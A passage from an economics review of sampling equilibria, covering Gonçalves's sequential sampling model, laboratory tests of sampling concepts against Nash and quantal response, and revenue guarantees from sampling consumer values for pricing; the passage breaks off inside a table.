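Given her prior, the player is certain that she will eventually stop sampling. Payoffs are bounded and costs accumulate, so she cannot expect to gain from a search that might never end. But her prior is spread over all possible distributions of the others' actions, so she could be certain of stopping even if she would never stop under the actual one. To prove that an equilibrium exists, Gonçalves must therefore show that the player stops whatever the others actually do.

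If the prior has full support, the player stops after a bounded number of observations. As observations accumulate, her posterior concentrates around the shares in her sample, at a minimum speed that depends only on the number of observations. Each new observation therefore changes her belief, and with it V, less and less. After some number T of observations, the expected gain from one more is below c for every possible sample. The probability of each action is then a sum of finitely many products, as in the fixed-sample models, so Brouwer's theorem applies.

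If the prior excludes the truth, a player may sample forever. In an example from Gonçalves's appendix, a player chooses a or b and gets 1 if her opponent has chosen the same action. The opponent can also stay out, in which case she gets 0. She is sure that he stays out a third of the time. She thinks it equally likely that he plays a with probability 1/2 and b with probability 1/6, or the other way round. In fact he always stays out, so her samples never change her beliefs.

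At the start, either action gives her an expected payoff of 1/3. Seeing an a would raise her expected payoff from playing a to 5/12, and likewise for b. She expects to see an a or a b with probability 2/3, so an observation is worth 2/3 × (5/12 − 1/3) = 1/18. Instead she sees that he has stayed out. This is equally likely under both of her hypotheses, so her belief does not change and the next observation is again worth 1/18. If c is below 1/18, she never stops, and no equilibrium exists. (Gonçalves puts the gain at 1/3, but these payoffs give 1/18, so the example still works, for a narrower range of costs.) If her prior had full support, she would have given some weight to the possibility that he nearly always stays out, and would have learned from each observation that the next was unlikely to be useful.

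### A worked example: matching pennies

In matching pennies, a Matcher and a Clasher each choose a or b. Suppose the Matcher gets 1.5 if both choose a and 1 if both choose b, while the Clasher gets 1 if their choices differ. All other payoffs are 0. Let p be the share of Matchers who play a and q the share of Clashers who do.

In Nash equilibrium the Clasher must be indifferent, so p = 0.5. The Matcher must be indifferent too, so 1.5q = 1 − q and q = 0.4.

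Suppose that both start from a uniform prior and pay 0.05 per observation. The Matcher estimates q as (number of a's + 1)/(number of observations + 2). Playing a is worth 1.5 times this estimate, and playing b is worth 1 minus the estimate.

| What the Matcher has seen | Her estimate of q | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | buys an observation |
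| a | 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | stops and plays a |
| b | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | buys another |
| b, then a | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.73 | stops and plays a |
| b, then b | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | stops and plays b |

A Matcher who has seen one b will play a if the next observation is an a and b if it is another b, and she expects 0.75 either way. Continuing is therefore worth 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, more than the 0.67 from playing b now. At the start, she expects an a or a b with equal probability, so continuing is worth (1.00 + 0.70)/2 − 0.05 = 0.80. The values of continuing in the last two rows take into account that after one a and two b's she would be indifferent between her actions and would buy a fourth observation.

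The Clasher's problem is simpler. With no observations, either action is worth 0.50 to him. After one, he thinks it 2/3 likely that his opponent will play the action he has seen, so playing the other is worth 0.67. Taking the first observation is therefore worth 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62. A second would bring the value down to 0.63, so he stops after one and plays the action he has not seen.

The Clasher plays a when he sees a b, so q = 1 − p. The Matcher plays b only if she sees two b's, so p = 1 − (1 − q)². Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = 1 − p², so p ≈ 0.618 and q ≈ 0.382.

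If the Matcher gets 1 for matching on either action, she is in the same position as the Clasher. She buys one observation and copies it, so p = q. Since q = 1 − p, both equal 0.5, as in Nash equilibrium. Raising her payoff for matching on a from 1 to 1.5 therefore raises the share of Matchers who play a from 0.5 to 0.618. In Nash equilibrium that share stays at 0.5, and only the Clasher's behaviour changes.

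### The own-payoff effect

Experimenters have repeatedly found an *own-payoff effect*, in which players choose an action more often when its payoff rises, even in games like matching pennies. The effect is absent in Nash equilibrium, because each player mixes so as to keep the other indifferent, and that mixture depends only on the other player's payoffs. Gonçalves proves that the effect arises in sequential sampling equilibrium for every game with the structure of matching pennies and any priors with full support.

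The proof starts with a single player facing an opponent whose behaviour is fixed. If the payoff of a rises, she needs less evidence to stop and play a, and more evidence to stop and play b. A higher payoff also makes information more valuable at some beliefs, but she takes extra observations only where she would previously have stopped and played b, so they cannot make her less likely to play a. For example, after seeing one b, the Matcher stops and plays b if the payoff is 1. If the payoff is 1.5, she takes another observation and may then play a. This part of the result holds for any finite number of actions.

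Matchers play a more often when Clashers do, and Clashers play it less often when Matchers play it more. One response curve rises and the other falls, so they cross only once and the game has a unique equilibrium. Raising the Matcher's payoff for a lifts her curve, so in the new equilibrium Matchers play a more often (higher p) and Clashers play it less often (lower q).

With a fixed cost and a uniform prior, raising the Matcher's payoff for matching on a shifts the equilibrium in steps, because she changes her behaviour only when the higher payoff changes a decision to stop sampling. With c = 0.05, the equilibrium stays at 0.5 and 0.5 until that payoff exceeds 1.3.

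| Payoff for matching on a | Matcher's stopping rule | p | q | Nash p | Nash q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one observation, then copies it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | plays a at the first a, or b after two b's | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2.1 | plays a at the first a, or b after three b's | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | no observations, always plays a | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

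The last row is an odd result. Above a payoff of about 2.17, playing a looks so good to a Matcher with a uniform prior that she doesn't think information worth 0.05. All Matchers then play a, every Clasher sees an a and plays b, and the Matchers always get 0. A single observation would have shown any of them a b, and two would have been enough to raise suspicion. Yet every new Matcher repeats the mistake, because she starts from the same uniform prior as her predecessors and none of them passes on what happened. The model takes priors as given and includes nothing that would adjust them to a population's experience. For this reason, Gonçalves's result that a unique Nash equilibrium implies a unique sequential sampling equilibrium, and the reverse, applies when players without a weakly dominant action sample at least once. (A weakly dominant action is never worse than any other, whatever the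 opponent does.)

Gonçalves shows that in games with two players and two actions each, a player who has bought at least one observation strictly prefers one action when she stops, and that action is always the best response to the last observation. Suppose instead that the Matcher stopped after observing b left her indifferent. Before that observation, her estimate of q was higher, so she would have played a. She would also have played a if she had observed a. Since a was optimal whichever she observed, the observation could not have been worth buying.

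### The prediction about speed

Because players decide when to stop, the model also makes predictions about how long they take. In Gonçalves's terms, a player chooses an action "more often and faster" if, for every t, the probability that she stops within t observations and chooses that action is at least as high as before. If the Matcher's payoff for a rises, in equilibrium the Clasher plays b more often and faster, and a less often and slower. Models with a fixed sample make no such prediction.

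In the worked example, the Clasher always takes one observation, so he cannot stop any earlier. Suppose each observation costs him 0.022. After the first, stopping is worth 0.667 and continuing 0.671, so he takes another. If the two agree, he stops, because stopping is worth 0.750 and continuing 0.728. If they differ, he takes a third. He then stops and plays against the majority, because stopping is worth 0.600 and continuing 0.598.

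If half of the Matchers play a, a Clasher plays b half of the time, and half of these choices come after only two observations. If the share of Matchers playing a rises to 0.6, he plays b with probability 0.65 and a with probability 0.35. Of his b choices, 56 per cent come after two observations, compared with only 45 per cent of his a choices. This is because a Clasher who ends up playing a has more often seen a Matcher play a, which favoured b, and kept sampling. His payoffs and sampling cost are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what he sees.

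An experimenter who records choices and decision times can look for this pattern without knowing the players' priors or costs, if longer decisions reflect more sampling.

### Thresholds that narrow

The Matcher estimates q at 1/2 in two rows of her table. In the first, before sampling, she buys an observation. In the second, after observing a b and an a, she stops. Her actions have the same expected payoffs in both cases, but her belief is firmer in the second, so another observation would move it less.

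Gonçalves proves a general version for games with two actions, payoffs that are linear in the opponent's distribution, and Beta priors. A player keeps sampling as long as her estimate lies between a lower and an upper threshold. The thresholds depend on t, the weight of her prior plus the number of observations. As t grows, the lower threshold rises and the upper one falls, until both reach the *indifference point*, the estimate at which both actions are equally good. Psychologists and neuroscientists call such thresholds "collapsing boundaries".

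The proof also shows when they meet. One more observation is most useful to a player whose estimate is exactly at the indifference point m. Its expected benefit there is

K × m(1 − m)/(t + 1),

where K is the sum of what she loses by choosing wrongly against a sure a and against a sure b. For the Matcher with a payoff of 1.5, K = 2.5 and m = 0.4, so the benefit is 0.6/(t + 1). At a cost of 0.05, it no longer exceeds the cost once t reaches 11. Her uniform prior has a weight of 2, so she would never take more than nine observations, however evenly balanced they were. For the Clasher, K = 2 and m = 0.5, and the limit is seven.

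A player who samples for a long time must therefore have stayed close to indifference throughout, so a long decision is a sign of a weak preference. In the example with a cost of 0.022, Clashers who stop after two observations put the probability of winning at 3/4, and those who stop after three put it at 3/5. Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki had derived a similar result in 2018 for one person choosing between two options of unknown value.

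Whether the thresholds narrow depends on what the player is uncertain about. Suppose a Clasher is sure that either 70 per cent of Matchers play a or 30 per cent do, and considers these equally likely. His belief then depends only on the difference between the numbers of a's and b's he has seen. After five of each, his belief is the same as at the start, so if an observation was worth buying then, it still is. His thresholds stay fixed and his sampling has no upper limit, as in the problem with two possible states that Blackwell and colleagues solved. With a uniform prior, he would instead infer from five of each that the true share is probably close to 1/2, in which case his choice hardly matters, so the benefit of the next observation falls from 0.167 at the start to 0.038.

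### Higher stakes and more sophisticated play

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten has the same effect on her sampling as dividing the cost of an observation by ten. Either change makes her sample longer, meaning that the probability that she has stopped by any given number of observations falls or stays the same. Gonçalves links this to a standard measure of strategic sophistication.

An action is *1-rationalizable* if it is a best response to some distribution of the others' actions. For k > 1, it is *k-rationalizable* if it is a best response to some distribution of the others' (k − 1)-rationalizable actions. It is *rationalizable* if it is k-rationalizable for every k. Game theorists usually interpret k as a number of steps of reasoning. A player who takes only 1-rationalizable actions is rational, one who takes only 2-rationalizable actions acts as if she also believed that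 the others are rational, and so on.

Gonçalves proves that, for any game, any priors with full support and any k, players choose only k-rationalizable actions in every sequential sampling equilibrium if every player's sampling cost is low enough.

If the Clasher's payoffs in the worked example are changed so that b is better for him whatever the Matcher does, playing a is not 1-rationalizable for him. For the Matcher, who still gets 1.5 for matching on a and 1 for matching on b, playing a is 1-rationalizable but not 2-rationalizable. It would be her best action if many Clashers played a, but no rational Clasher does. She doesn't know his payoffs and starts from a uniform prior. If an observation costs 0.10, she buys none, plays a and gets 0. If it costs less than 1/12 (about 0.083), she buys one and sees a b. She then buys at least one more, sees only b's, and plays b. She also ends up playing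 b if her payoffs double and the cost stays at 0.10, because this is equivalent to halving the cost to 0.05.

The general proof repeats this step:

1. No player ever takes an action that is not 1-rationalizable, because she always chooses a best response to her belief.
2. Suppose all players use only (k − 1)-rationalizable actions. Every sample then contains only such actions. After enough observations, a player's posterior gives nearly all its weight to distributions close to those in which the others use no other actions.
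3. With such a belief, only k-rationalizable actions are optimal.
4. If costs are low enough, every player takes that many observations, except a player with an action that is best whatever the others do, who has no need to sample.

Every game in the model has finitely many actions, so eliminating those that are not rationalizable takes finitely many rounds, and players choose only rationalizable actions when sampling costs are low enough. They act as if they had reasoned about each other's rationality, although they have only counted what they saw. In the terms of the first section, enough hard information substitutes for soft information.

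Gonçalves contrasts this with level-k models, in which each person carries out a fixed number of steps of reasoning. In these models, raising the stakes changes nothing, because the number of steps is a characteristic of the person. An exception is a 2016 model by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, in which people weigh the effort of each step against its benefit, but decision time in that model is not random.

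The theorem does not specify how low the costs must be in a particular game, and it allows players to choose actions that are not rationalizable when costs are above that level. It also places no restriction on play in games where every action is rationalizable, such as matching pennies with its original payoffs. Determining whether play in those games converges to Nash equilibrium as costs fall towards zero requires a different argument.

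### Pricing information by entropy

Many economists who study costly information use another approach, rational inattention. A player may choose any signal about what she wants to know, however precise, and pays in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a belief that gives probabilities μ₁, …, μₙ to n possibilities is

H(μ) = −Σᵢ μᵢ ln μᵢ.

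Entropy is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A signal that moves a player's beliefs from 50:50 to 90:10 reduces entropy from 0.69 to 0.33.

In Gonçalves's model, by contrast, an observation costs the same whatever the player already believes. The Matcher's first observation would reduce her uncertainty about q by 0.193 on average, and a second, after a b, by only 0.137, because she already has some idea of what it will be. With entropy pricing, if the first cost 0.05, the second would cost about 0.035. This rule may suit a player who mainly wants to save mental effort, since unsurprising news takes little effort to absorb. It is less suitable for a seller who pays a research firm a fixed fee for each interview.

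The player's freedom to design her signal also matters. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) restates a standard result for this type of model: at the optimum, each signal leads to exactly one action, and no two signals lead to the same action, because the player could save money by merging them. The Matcher in the worked example cannot merge her signals. She plays a either after seeing an a, with an estimate of 2/3, or after a b and an a, with an estimate of 1/2. Two Matchers can therefore choose the same action with different beliefs and after different lengths of time. With optimal entropy-priced signals, everyone who starts from the same prior and chooses a has the same belief, and the model does not include decision time.

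Sequential sampling can be compatible with an entropy cost of information. Hébert and Woodford's *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling* considers a decision maker who accumulates evidence continuously. It shows that in a broad class of cases, the resulting choice frequencies are the same as in a one-off problem with a suitable cost of information, and that the entropy cost is among those that can be derived this way. Theorists can also describe a stopping rule by the distribution of beliefs when sampling ends. *Collective Sampling* (2023) uses this approach to study groups, such as committees, that decide together when to stop, and finds that giving more coalitions the power to decide typically reduces learning.

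Such translations deal with what a player expects before she starts sampling, which in a game may differ from what happens. With a uniform prior, the Matcher expects to need a second observation half of the time, for an average of 1.5 observations. In equilibrium, 62 per cent of Clashers play b, and she takes 1.62 on average. Gonçalves's predictions about choices and times concern the actual average.

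The two approaches also differ in what players are uncertain about. In models of rational inattention in games, players usually know how the others behave in equilibrium and pay to learn about something outside the game, such as a product's quality or the state of the economy. *Coordination with sequential information acquisition* (Liao and Szkup, 2026) studies a global game in which players can buy information in stages. A global game is a coordination game in which each player receives a noisy private signal about an outside condition that affects payoffs. Liao and Szkup find that the likelihood of coordinating on the worse equilibrium does not depend on the precision, cost or availability of the additional information.

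Gonçalves notes that if the game involves no outside uncertainty, the equilibria of these models are the Nash equilibria, because players' beliefs about each other are already correct. The Matcher would then play action a half of the time, whether matching on it paid her 1, 1.5 or 2.5.

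## Laboratory tests of sampling models

Experimenters can set a game's payoffs and record every choice, but they rarely see the sample on which a subject bases a choice. Most laboratory tests of sampling models are therefore indirect, comparing a model's predictions with how often subjects take each action, how long they take to decide or what they believe. A few experimenters have instead given subjects data on past play.

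### Twelve games and five predictions

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, compared five equilibrium concepts on twelve games. Each game had two players, two actions per player, and a single Nash equilibrium, in mixed strategies. The subjects were 864 students at the University of Bonn, in 108 groups of eight, with four people in each role. Each group played one game for 200 rounds, with opponents matched at random each round. Subjects knew both players' payoffs and saw their opponent's choice after every round, but they could not take notes.

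Besides Nash equilibrium, the comparison included:

- Quantal response equilibrium, in which players correctly anticipate how the others behave but choose by the logit rule, so they sometimes make mistakes. Its parameter λ is the inverse of Osawa's noise η. Selten and Chmura fitted a single λ to all twelve games.
- Action-sampling equilibrium, which is Osborne and Rubinstein's sampling equilibrium with seven observations per player.
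- Payoff-sampling equilibrium, in which players try each of their own actions six times.
- Impulse balance equilibrium, Selten's own proposal, which involves no optimization. After each round, a player compares her payoff with what the other action would have paid, and any shortfall pushes her towards that action. Losses below the payoff she could have guaranteed herself count double. In equilibrium, the pushes in the two directions cancel out on average.

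For each group, Selten and Chmura calculated the squared distance between the observed shares of the actions and the predicted ones. Averaged over the twelve games, their published figures were:

| Concept | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.0096 |
| Payoff sampling | 0.0101 |
| Action sampling | 0.0118 |
| Quantal response | 0.0276 |
| Nash | 0.0320 |

Results varied between groups that played the same game, so even a perfect prediction of each game's average would have scored about 0.006. Payoff sampling's score did not differ significantly from that of either of its neighbours in the table, but the gap between the top three concepts and the bottom two was statistically significant.

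### The recalculation

Some of these figures were wrong. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2009), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'*, reanalysed the data and found that Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four concepts fitted about equally well. Their 2011 published comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reports the same result.

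Much of the change came from the fitted parameters. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) gives the corrected λ for quantal response equilibrium as 1.05 instead of 8.84, and the corrected sample size for action sampling as 12 instead of 7. With λ = 8.84, a player picks an action worth one point more about 7,000 times as often as the alternative, so quantal response equilibrium hardly differs from Nash equilibrium. With λ = 1.05, the ratio is about three.

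The first of the twelve games shows the effect. Its payoffs, with the row player's first, were:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Up is better for the row player only if more than 10/11 of column players choose Left. With seven observations, he therefore plays Up only if all seven were Left. Similarly, the column player plays Left only if all seven of her observations were Down. If p is the share of Up and q the share of Left, then p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷, which gives p ≈ 0.06 and q ≈ 0.66. With twelve observations, each player makes the same choice even with one exception, because 11/12 is more than 10/11, and the shares become p ≈ 0.09 and q ≈ 0.70.

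| | Share of Up | Share of Left |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, average of 12 groups | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Nash | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Quantal response, λ = 8.84 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Action sampling, 7 observations | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Action sampling, 12 observations | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Payoff sampling, 6 trials of each action | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Impulse balance | 0.07 | 0.58 |

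The correction also removed some psychological support for the model. Selten and Chmura had chosen seven observations because of George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven" in short-term memory. They tried only sizes from two to ten, not twelve, and before the correction seven fitted best.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four concepts are equally good. Using a different statistical test, they found that both sampling concepts fitted significantly better than quantal response over all twelve games, and that quantal response never fitted significantly better than either sampling concept or impulse balance. Brunner and colleagues had also reanalysed older experiments and reported that the other non-Nash concepts beat impulse balance once they, too, gave extra weight to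 losses. Selten and colleagues replied that this result came from a single game. In their own twelve games, the same change made both sampling concepts fit worse.

Both sides agree that Nash equilibrium did worst. The advantage of sampling over quantal response is much smaller than it appeared in the original table, and it depends on using one λ for all games. Selten and Chmura defend this restriction by arguing that each game of this type gives only two numbers to predict, so a separate λ for each game would mean fitting one parameter for every two predictions.

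Sampling models have a similar problem, because their best-fitting sample size varies between data sets. In the data sets that Brunner and colleagues analysed, it ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling, while λ ranged from 0 to 3.62. Selten and colleagues attribute the variation to the small size of some data sets, one of which had only eight independent groups. In Gonçalves's model, players choose when to stop sampling, so the sample size can depend on the game, but he would have to derive it from payoffs and costs instead of fitting it afterwards.

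In six of the twelve games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Selten and Chmura gave each of these a twin by adding a constant bonus to the row player's payoffs when the column player chooses Right, and to the column player's payoffs when the row player chooses Up. Players can't affect their own bonus, so best responses don't change, and neither do the predictions of Nash equilibrium, quantal response or action sampling. But in five of the six pairs, row players chose Up more often in the twin, where it gave their opponent the bonus. In the first pair, the share of Up rose from 0.08 to 0.14. Subjects in a pilot experiment had reported attempts to cooperate, which none of the five concepts allows for. With only six groups playing each twin, some of the difference may be chance.

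A model can also match overall shares without describing individual behaviour well. *Learning in experimental games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) turned action sampling into a learning rule, in which a player repeatedly samples opponents' earlier choices, and tested it on the same games. The rule reproduced the overall shares well, but experience-weighted attraction fitted individual choices from round to round better. That learning model combines the payoffs a player received with those she would have received from her other action.

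Noti hid one payoff at a time in the data and tried to recover it from the subjects' choices. All four alternatives to Nash equilibrium gave better estimates than Nash equilibrium did, though with some large errors. Action sampling can only narrow a payoff to a range, because its predictions change in steps as the payoff changes. In the game above, with twelve observations per player, the row player's payoff of 10 for Up against Left could be anything between about 9.9 and 11 without changing the prediction.

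### Shared resources and public goods

In a common-pool resource game, each member of a group decides how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery, leaving less for the others. *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi, 2015) compared payoff sampling with existing experimental data on such games. Its version of payoff sampling has no parameter to fit, and it reproduced three features of the data: choices that cluster around a single peak, lasting differences between subjects, and the persistent use of strictly dominated actions. Quantal response equilibrium could do the same, but only with a different λ for each game. Payoff sampling fitted better than quantal response equilibrium with one λ for all games.

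Mantilla, Sethi and Cárdenas later applied payoff sampling to public goods games, in which each person either keeps some money or pays it into a fund that benefits everyone. Suppose each of three people has 1 to keep or contribute, and every 1 in the fund pays 0.6 to each of them. Keeping the money always earns a person more, since contributing it returns only 0.6 to her. But a newcomer who tries each action once, with different partners each time, will prefer contributing if her partners happened to contribute more in that trial. In the S(1) equilibrium with positive contributions, about 28 per cent of people contribute. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody does, but it is unstable, because if 1 per cent of people contribute, about 2 per cent of newcomers will.

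Subjects may contribute out of generosity, or because they hope others will reciprocate. Experimenters also normally explain the rules, so subjects have less reason to sample their payoffs. To separate payoff sampling from generosity, an experimenter could hide the payoff formula or pair subjects with computers, which cannot benefit from contributions.

### Tests without data on other players

Subjects who receive no information about others' choices can sample only from memory or imagination. Gonçalves tests his predictions about decision times on data from such an experiment by Friedman and Ward (2022), in which subjects played six matching pennies games without feedback. Across the games, the Matcher's payoff for matching on a ranged from one twentieth to four times her payoff for matching on b, while the Clasher's payoffs stayed the same.

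As this payoff rose, Clashers chose b more often and faster, and a less often and more slowly, as the model implies. Subjects also estimated how likely their opponent was to play a. Clashers' estimates rose with the Matcher's payoff for a. The longer subjects took, the closer their estimates were to the indifference point. In a regression on 3,300 observations from both roles, the distance to that point fell by 2.96 for each unit increase in log decision time (standard error 0.79). Taking twice as long therefore went with an estimate about two points closer to indifference on a scale of 0 to 100.

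The effect is small, and it may partly reflect a difference between slow and fast people, because the regression controls for game and role but not for the individual. The standard error also doesn't account for subjects contributing more than one observation each. Gonçalves calls the results "suggestive evidence" and explicitly does not claim that his model fits better than others.

The missing feedback matters more for interpretation. Clashers expected more a's when the Matcher's payoff for a was higher, although they had never seen a Matcher choose. They may have recalled similar situations, as in Gonçalves's introspective reading, or reasoned from the Matcher's payoffs about what she would do. In the second case they used soft information, which players in his model do not need. The choices and times are compatible with both explanations.

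Earlier experimenters had found that slower decisions go with more sophisticated choices, but that could reflect differences between people. *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2023, revised 2025) provides a stronger test by raising the stakes, a cause the experimenter controls, in games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions step by step. Gonçalves reports that higher payoffs made subjects take longer and choose actions that survive more rounds of elimination. Subjects' beliefs also depended on their own stakes when the behaviour of the others stayed the same.

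These results count against level-k models and fit sequential sampling, but they also fit Alaoui and Penta's model, in which reasoning takes effort. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people think harder when more is at stake, but it does not show that they think by sampling.

### Giving subjects the data

The seller, shopper, voter and bidder collect data from outside, so experiments in which subjects receive data are closer to their situation. Selten and Chmura's subjects saw up to 200 choices by opponents but had to remember them. In *Recency, Records and Recaps* (2016), Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Peysakhovich tested whether memory is the obstacle. Their subjects repeatedly faced a buying problem with adverse selection, in which a low offer succeeds only when the object is worth little. They reacted mainly to the latest outcomes. A record of past outcomes did little to improve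 their offers, but seeing averages brought them most of the way to the best offer.

The experiment was a decision problem, not a game between subjects, but it matters for the choice of k. In the models, a player with a long record has a large sample and nearly knows the truth. A subject who has a long record but attends only to the last few entries behaves as if her sample were small. The averages helped because subjects did not have to do the inference themselves.

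In other experiments, subjects saw the exact payoff of each action against the whole opposing population. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* reviews two such experiments, by Oprea and colleagues (2011) and Benndorf and colleagues (2016), on a bargaining game in which each player can insist or give way and both do badly if both insist. One population ended up insisting and the other giving way, so bargaining rarely failed. When players rely on small samples, the theory allows a different outcome, a lasting mixture of the two actions in which two insisting players often meet. To test this, the paper proposes repeating the experiment but showing each subject only her own opponent's behaviour.

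To match Gonçalves's model more directly, an experimenter could sell subjects records of earlier participants' choices, one at a time and at a stated price, before they choose an action. The experimenter would see what each subject sampled, when she stopped and which action she took, and could compare the purchases directly with stopping rules like those in the last section's worked example.

### Telling sampling from choice error

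Quantal response players choose the wrong action by mistake, while sampling players respond correctly to a misleading sample. The share of players choosing each action can be almost the same in both models, as the table for the first game shows, so comparing shares alone will rarely distinguish the models.

Tripling every payoff would help distinguish action sampling from quantal response. The best response to each sample stays the same, so action sampling with twelve observations still predicts a 0.70 share of Left. Quantal response with λ = 1.05 predicts 0.82 instead of 0.64, because mistakes now lose more. But this test cannot distinguish quantal response from sequential sampling, in which higher payoffs also change behaviour, by making players sample for longer.

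Players' beliefs can also help distinguish sampling models from quantal response equilibrium. In quantal response equilibrium, everyone in a given role has the same correct belief and only their choices vary, whereas in a sampling model beliefs vary from person to person and each person best responds to their own. Testing this requires a player's belief and choice from the same round, and experimenters can collect both. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016), 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, played a series of games and periodically reported how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was, after choosing but before seeing the result. Gonçalves cites Friedman and Ward's data as evidence that beliefs do vary, which quantal response equilibrium rules out. But beliefs can vary without sampling, for example because people reason differently.

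The most direct way to separate sampling error from choice error is to control the sample. One group of subjects would see twelve randomly drawn past choices before playing, and another would see the full distribution. Sampling error can affect only the first group, while choice error affects both. Existing evidence suggests that choice error would persist even with full information. In a 2019 experiment by Daniel Stephenson, which the hawk-dove paper also reviews, subjects saw the exact current payoff of each action, yet 10 to 20 per cent switched from better to worse actions. This result favours models such as Osawa's, which combine sampling with noisy choice, over models in which sampling is the only source of error.

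None of the experiments above compares a random sample with the full distribution in the same game. Stephenson, Oprea and Benndorf showed subjects exact payoffs, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich varied the form of the data, and Friedman and Ward collected subjects' beliefs without giving them any data on play.

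## Market research and pricing

If consumers answer honestly, a seller who surveys them before setting a price has a simpler problem than the players in the earlier sections. The most each consumer would pay does not depend on the seller's price, so he samples from a fixed distribution and does not need to solve for an equilibrium. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much revenue he can count on after a survey of a given size. The problem becomes a game when respondents know that their answers will affect the price, or when buyers or rival producers do the sampling.

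### One surveyed value, then two

Suppose the seller has no costs and posts a take-it-or-leave-it price p. A customer's value is the most she would pay, and F(p) is the share of customers whose value is below p. The seller then earns p(1 − F(p)) per customer on average. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

Now suppose the seller doesn't know the distribution. He asks one randomly chosen consumer for her value v and charges v to everyone else. On average he earns

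∫₀¹ v(1 − v) dv = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

per customer, two thirds of the best possible revenue. The shortfall has a simple form. Since p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², the seller loses the square of the distance between his price and 1/2, which averages 1/12 when the price is a random value.

With two surveyed values, a and b, where a is the lower, he can ask which price would have earned more from these two people. A price of a would have sold to both and earned 2a, while a price of b would have sold to one and earned b. He therefore charges b if b is at least 2a, and a otherwise. The two cases contribute

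2 ∫₀¹ ∫₀^(b/2) b(1 − b) da db = 1/12

2 ∫₀¹ ∫_(b/2)^b a(1 − a) da db = 5/48

where the factor 2 appears because either respondent may have the lower value. The sum is 9/48 = 3/16, or three quarters of the best revenue. With any number of respondents, choosing the price that would have earned the most from them is known as empirical revenue maximization, or the empirical rule for short.

The seller could have done as well with one respondent by charging less than that respondent's value v. A price of cv earns c/2 − c²/3 on average, which is highest at c = 3/4, where it again equals 3/16. Charging the average of two answers would earn more, 5/24, but only because the best price here is the average value. A seller who doesn't know the distribution can't be sure that either discounting or averaging will help.

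### What a single answer guarantees

Researchers therefore look for guarantees that hold for every distribution in a broad class. Let q be the probability of a sale, v(q) the price that produces it, and R(q) = q × v(q) the revenue. A distribution is regular if R is a concave function of q, so that its graph never bends upwards. *Revenue maximization with a single sample*, by Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2015), showed that setting the price equal to one surveyed value earns at least half of the best revenue for any regular distribution, as Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues recount in *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018).

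If the price is the value of a randomly chosen consumer, the probability of a sale is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so average revenue is the area under R. A concave curve lies on or above the straight lines that join its two ends to its peak. The area is therefore at least that of a triangle with base 1 and the same height as the peak, so average revenue is at least half the maximum. In the uniform example, the area is 1/6 and the triangle's area is 1/8.

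According to *Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014), no fixed rule for turning one answer into a price can guarantee more than half of the best possible revenue. *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015) showed that a seller who randomizes can do slightly better. The original improvement was about five billionths of the best revenue, and later work raised the guarantee to 50.2%.

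A second answer can lower revenue. Babaioff and colleagues consider a market in which a price of p sells with probability 1/p for any p between 1 and 10, and the top tenth of customers have values just above 10. Every price from 1 to 10 earns 1, so the seller loses revenue only if he charges slightly more than 10, which halves it on average. With one respondent, he does this a tenth of the time and earns 0.95 on average. With two, he does it mainly when one respondent is in the top tenth and the other's value is below 5, which happens 16 per cent of the time, and he earns about 0.92. They nevertheless prove that the empirical rule with two answers guarantees more than half of the best revenue for every regular distribution. They leave open whether the guarantee rises with each further answer.

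The guarantee for one answer is higher if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate (MHR), meaning that a small price increase drives away at least as large a fraction of the remaining buyers at a higher price as at a lower one. Uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition, but distributions with tails heavier than the exponential do not. Huang and colleagues found that a seller who discounts the surveyed value by a suitable fixed percentage is guaranteed 0.589 of the best revenue. More recent work has raised the guarantee to 0.644 and shown that no rule can guarantee more than 0.648.

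### How large a survey has to be

Suppose the seller wants to come within a fraction ε of the best revenue. Huang and colleagues determined, up to a logarithmic factor, how the number of interviews needed grows as ε shrinks. Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed that factor for the MHR and regular classes in *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*.

| Distribution of values | Interviews needed, up to a constant factor | Increase when ε is halved |
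|---|---|---|
| MHR | 1/ε^1.5 | 2.8 times |
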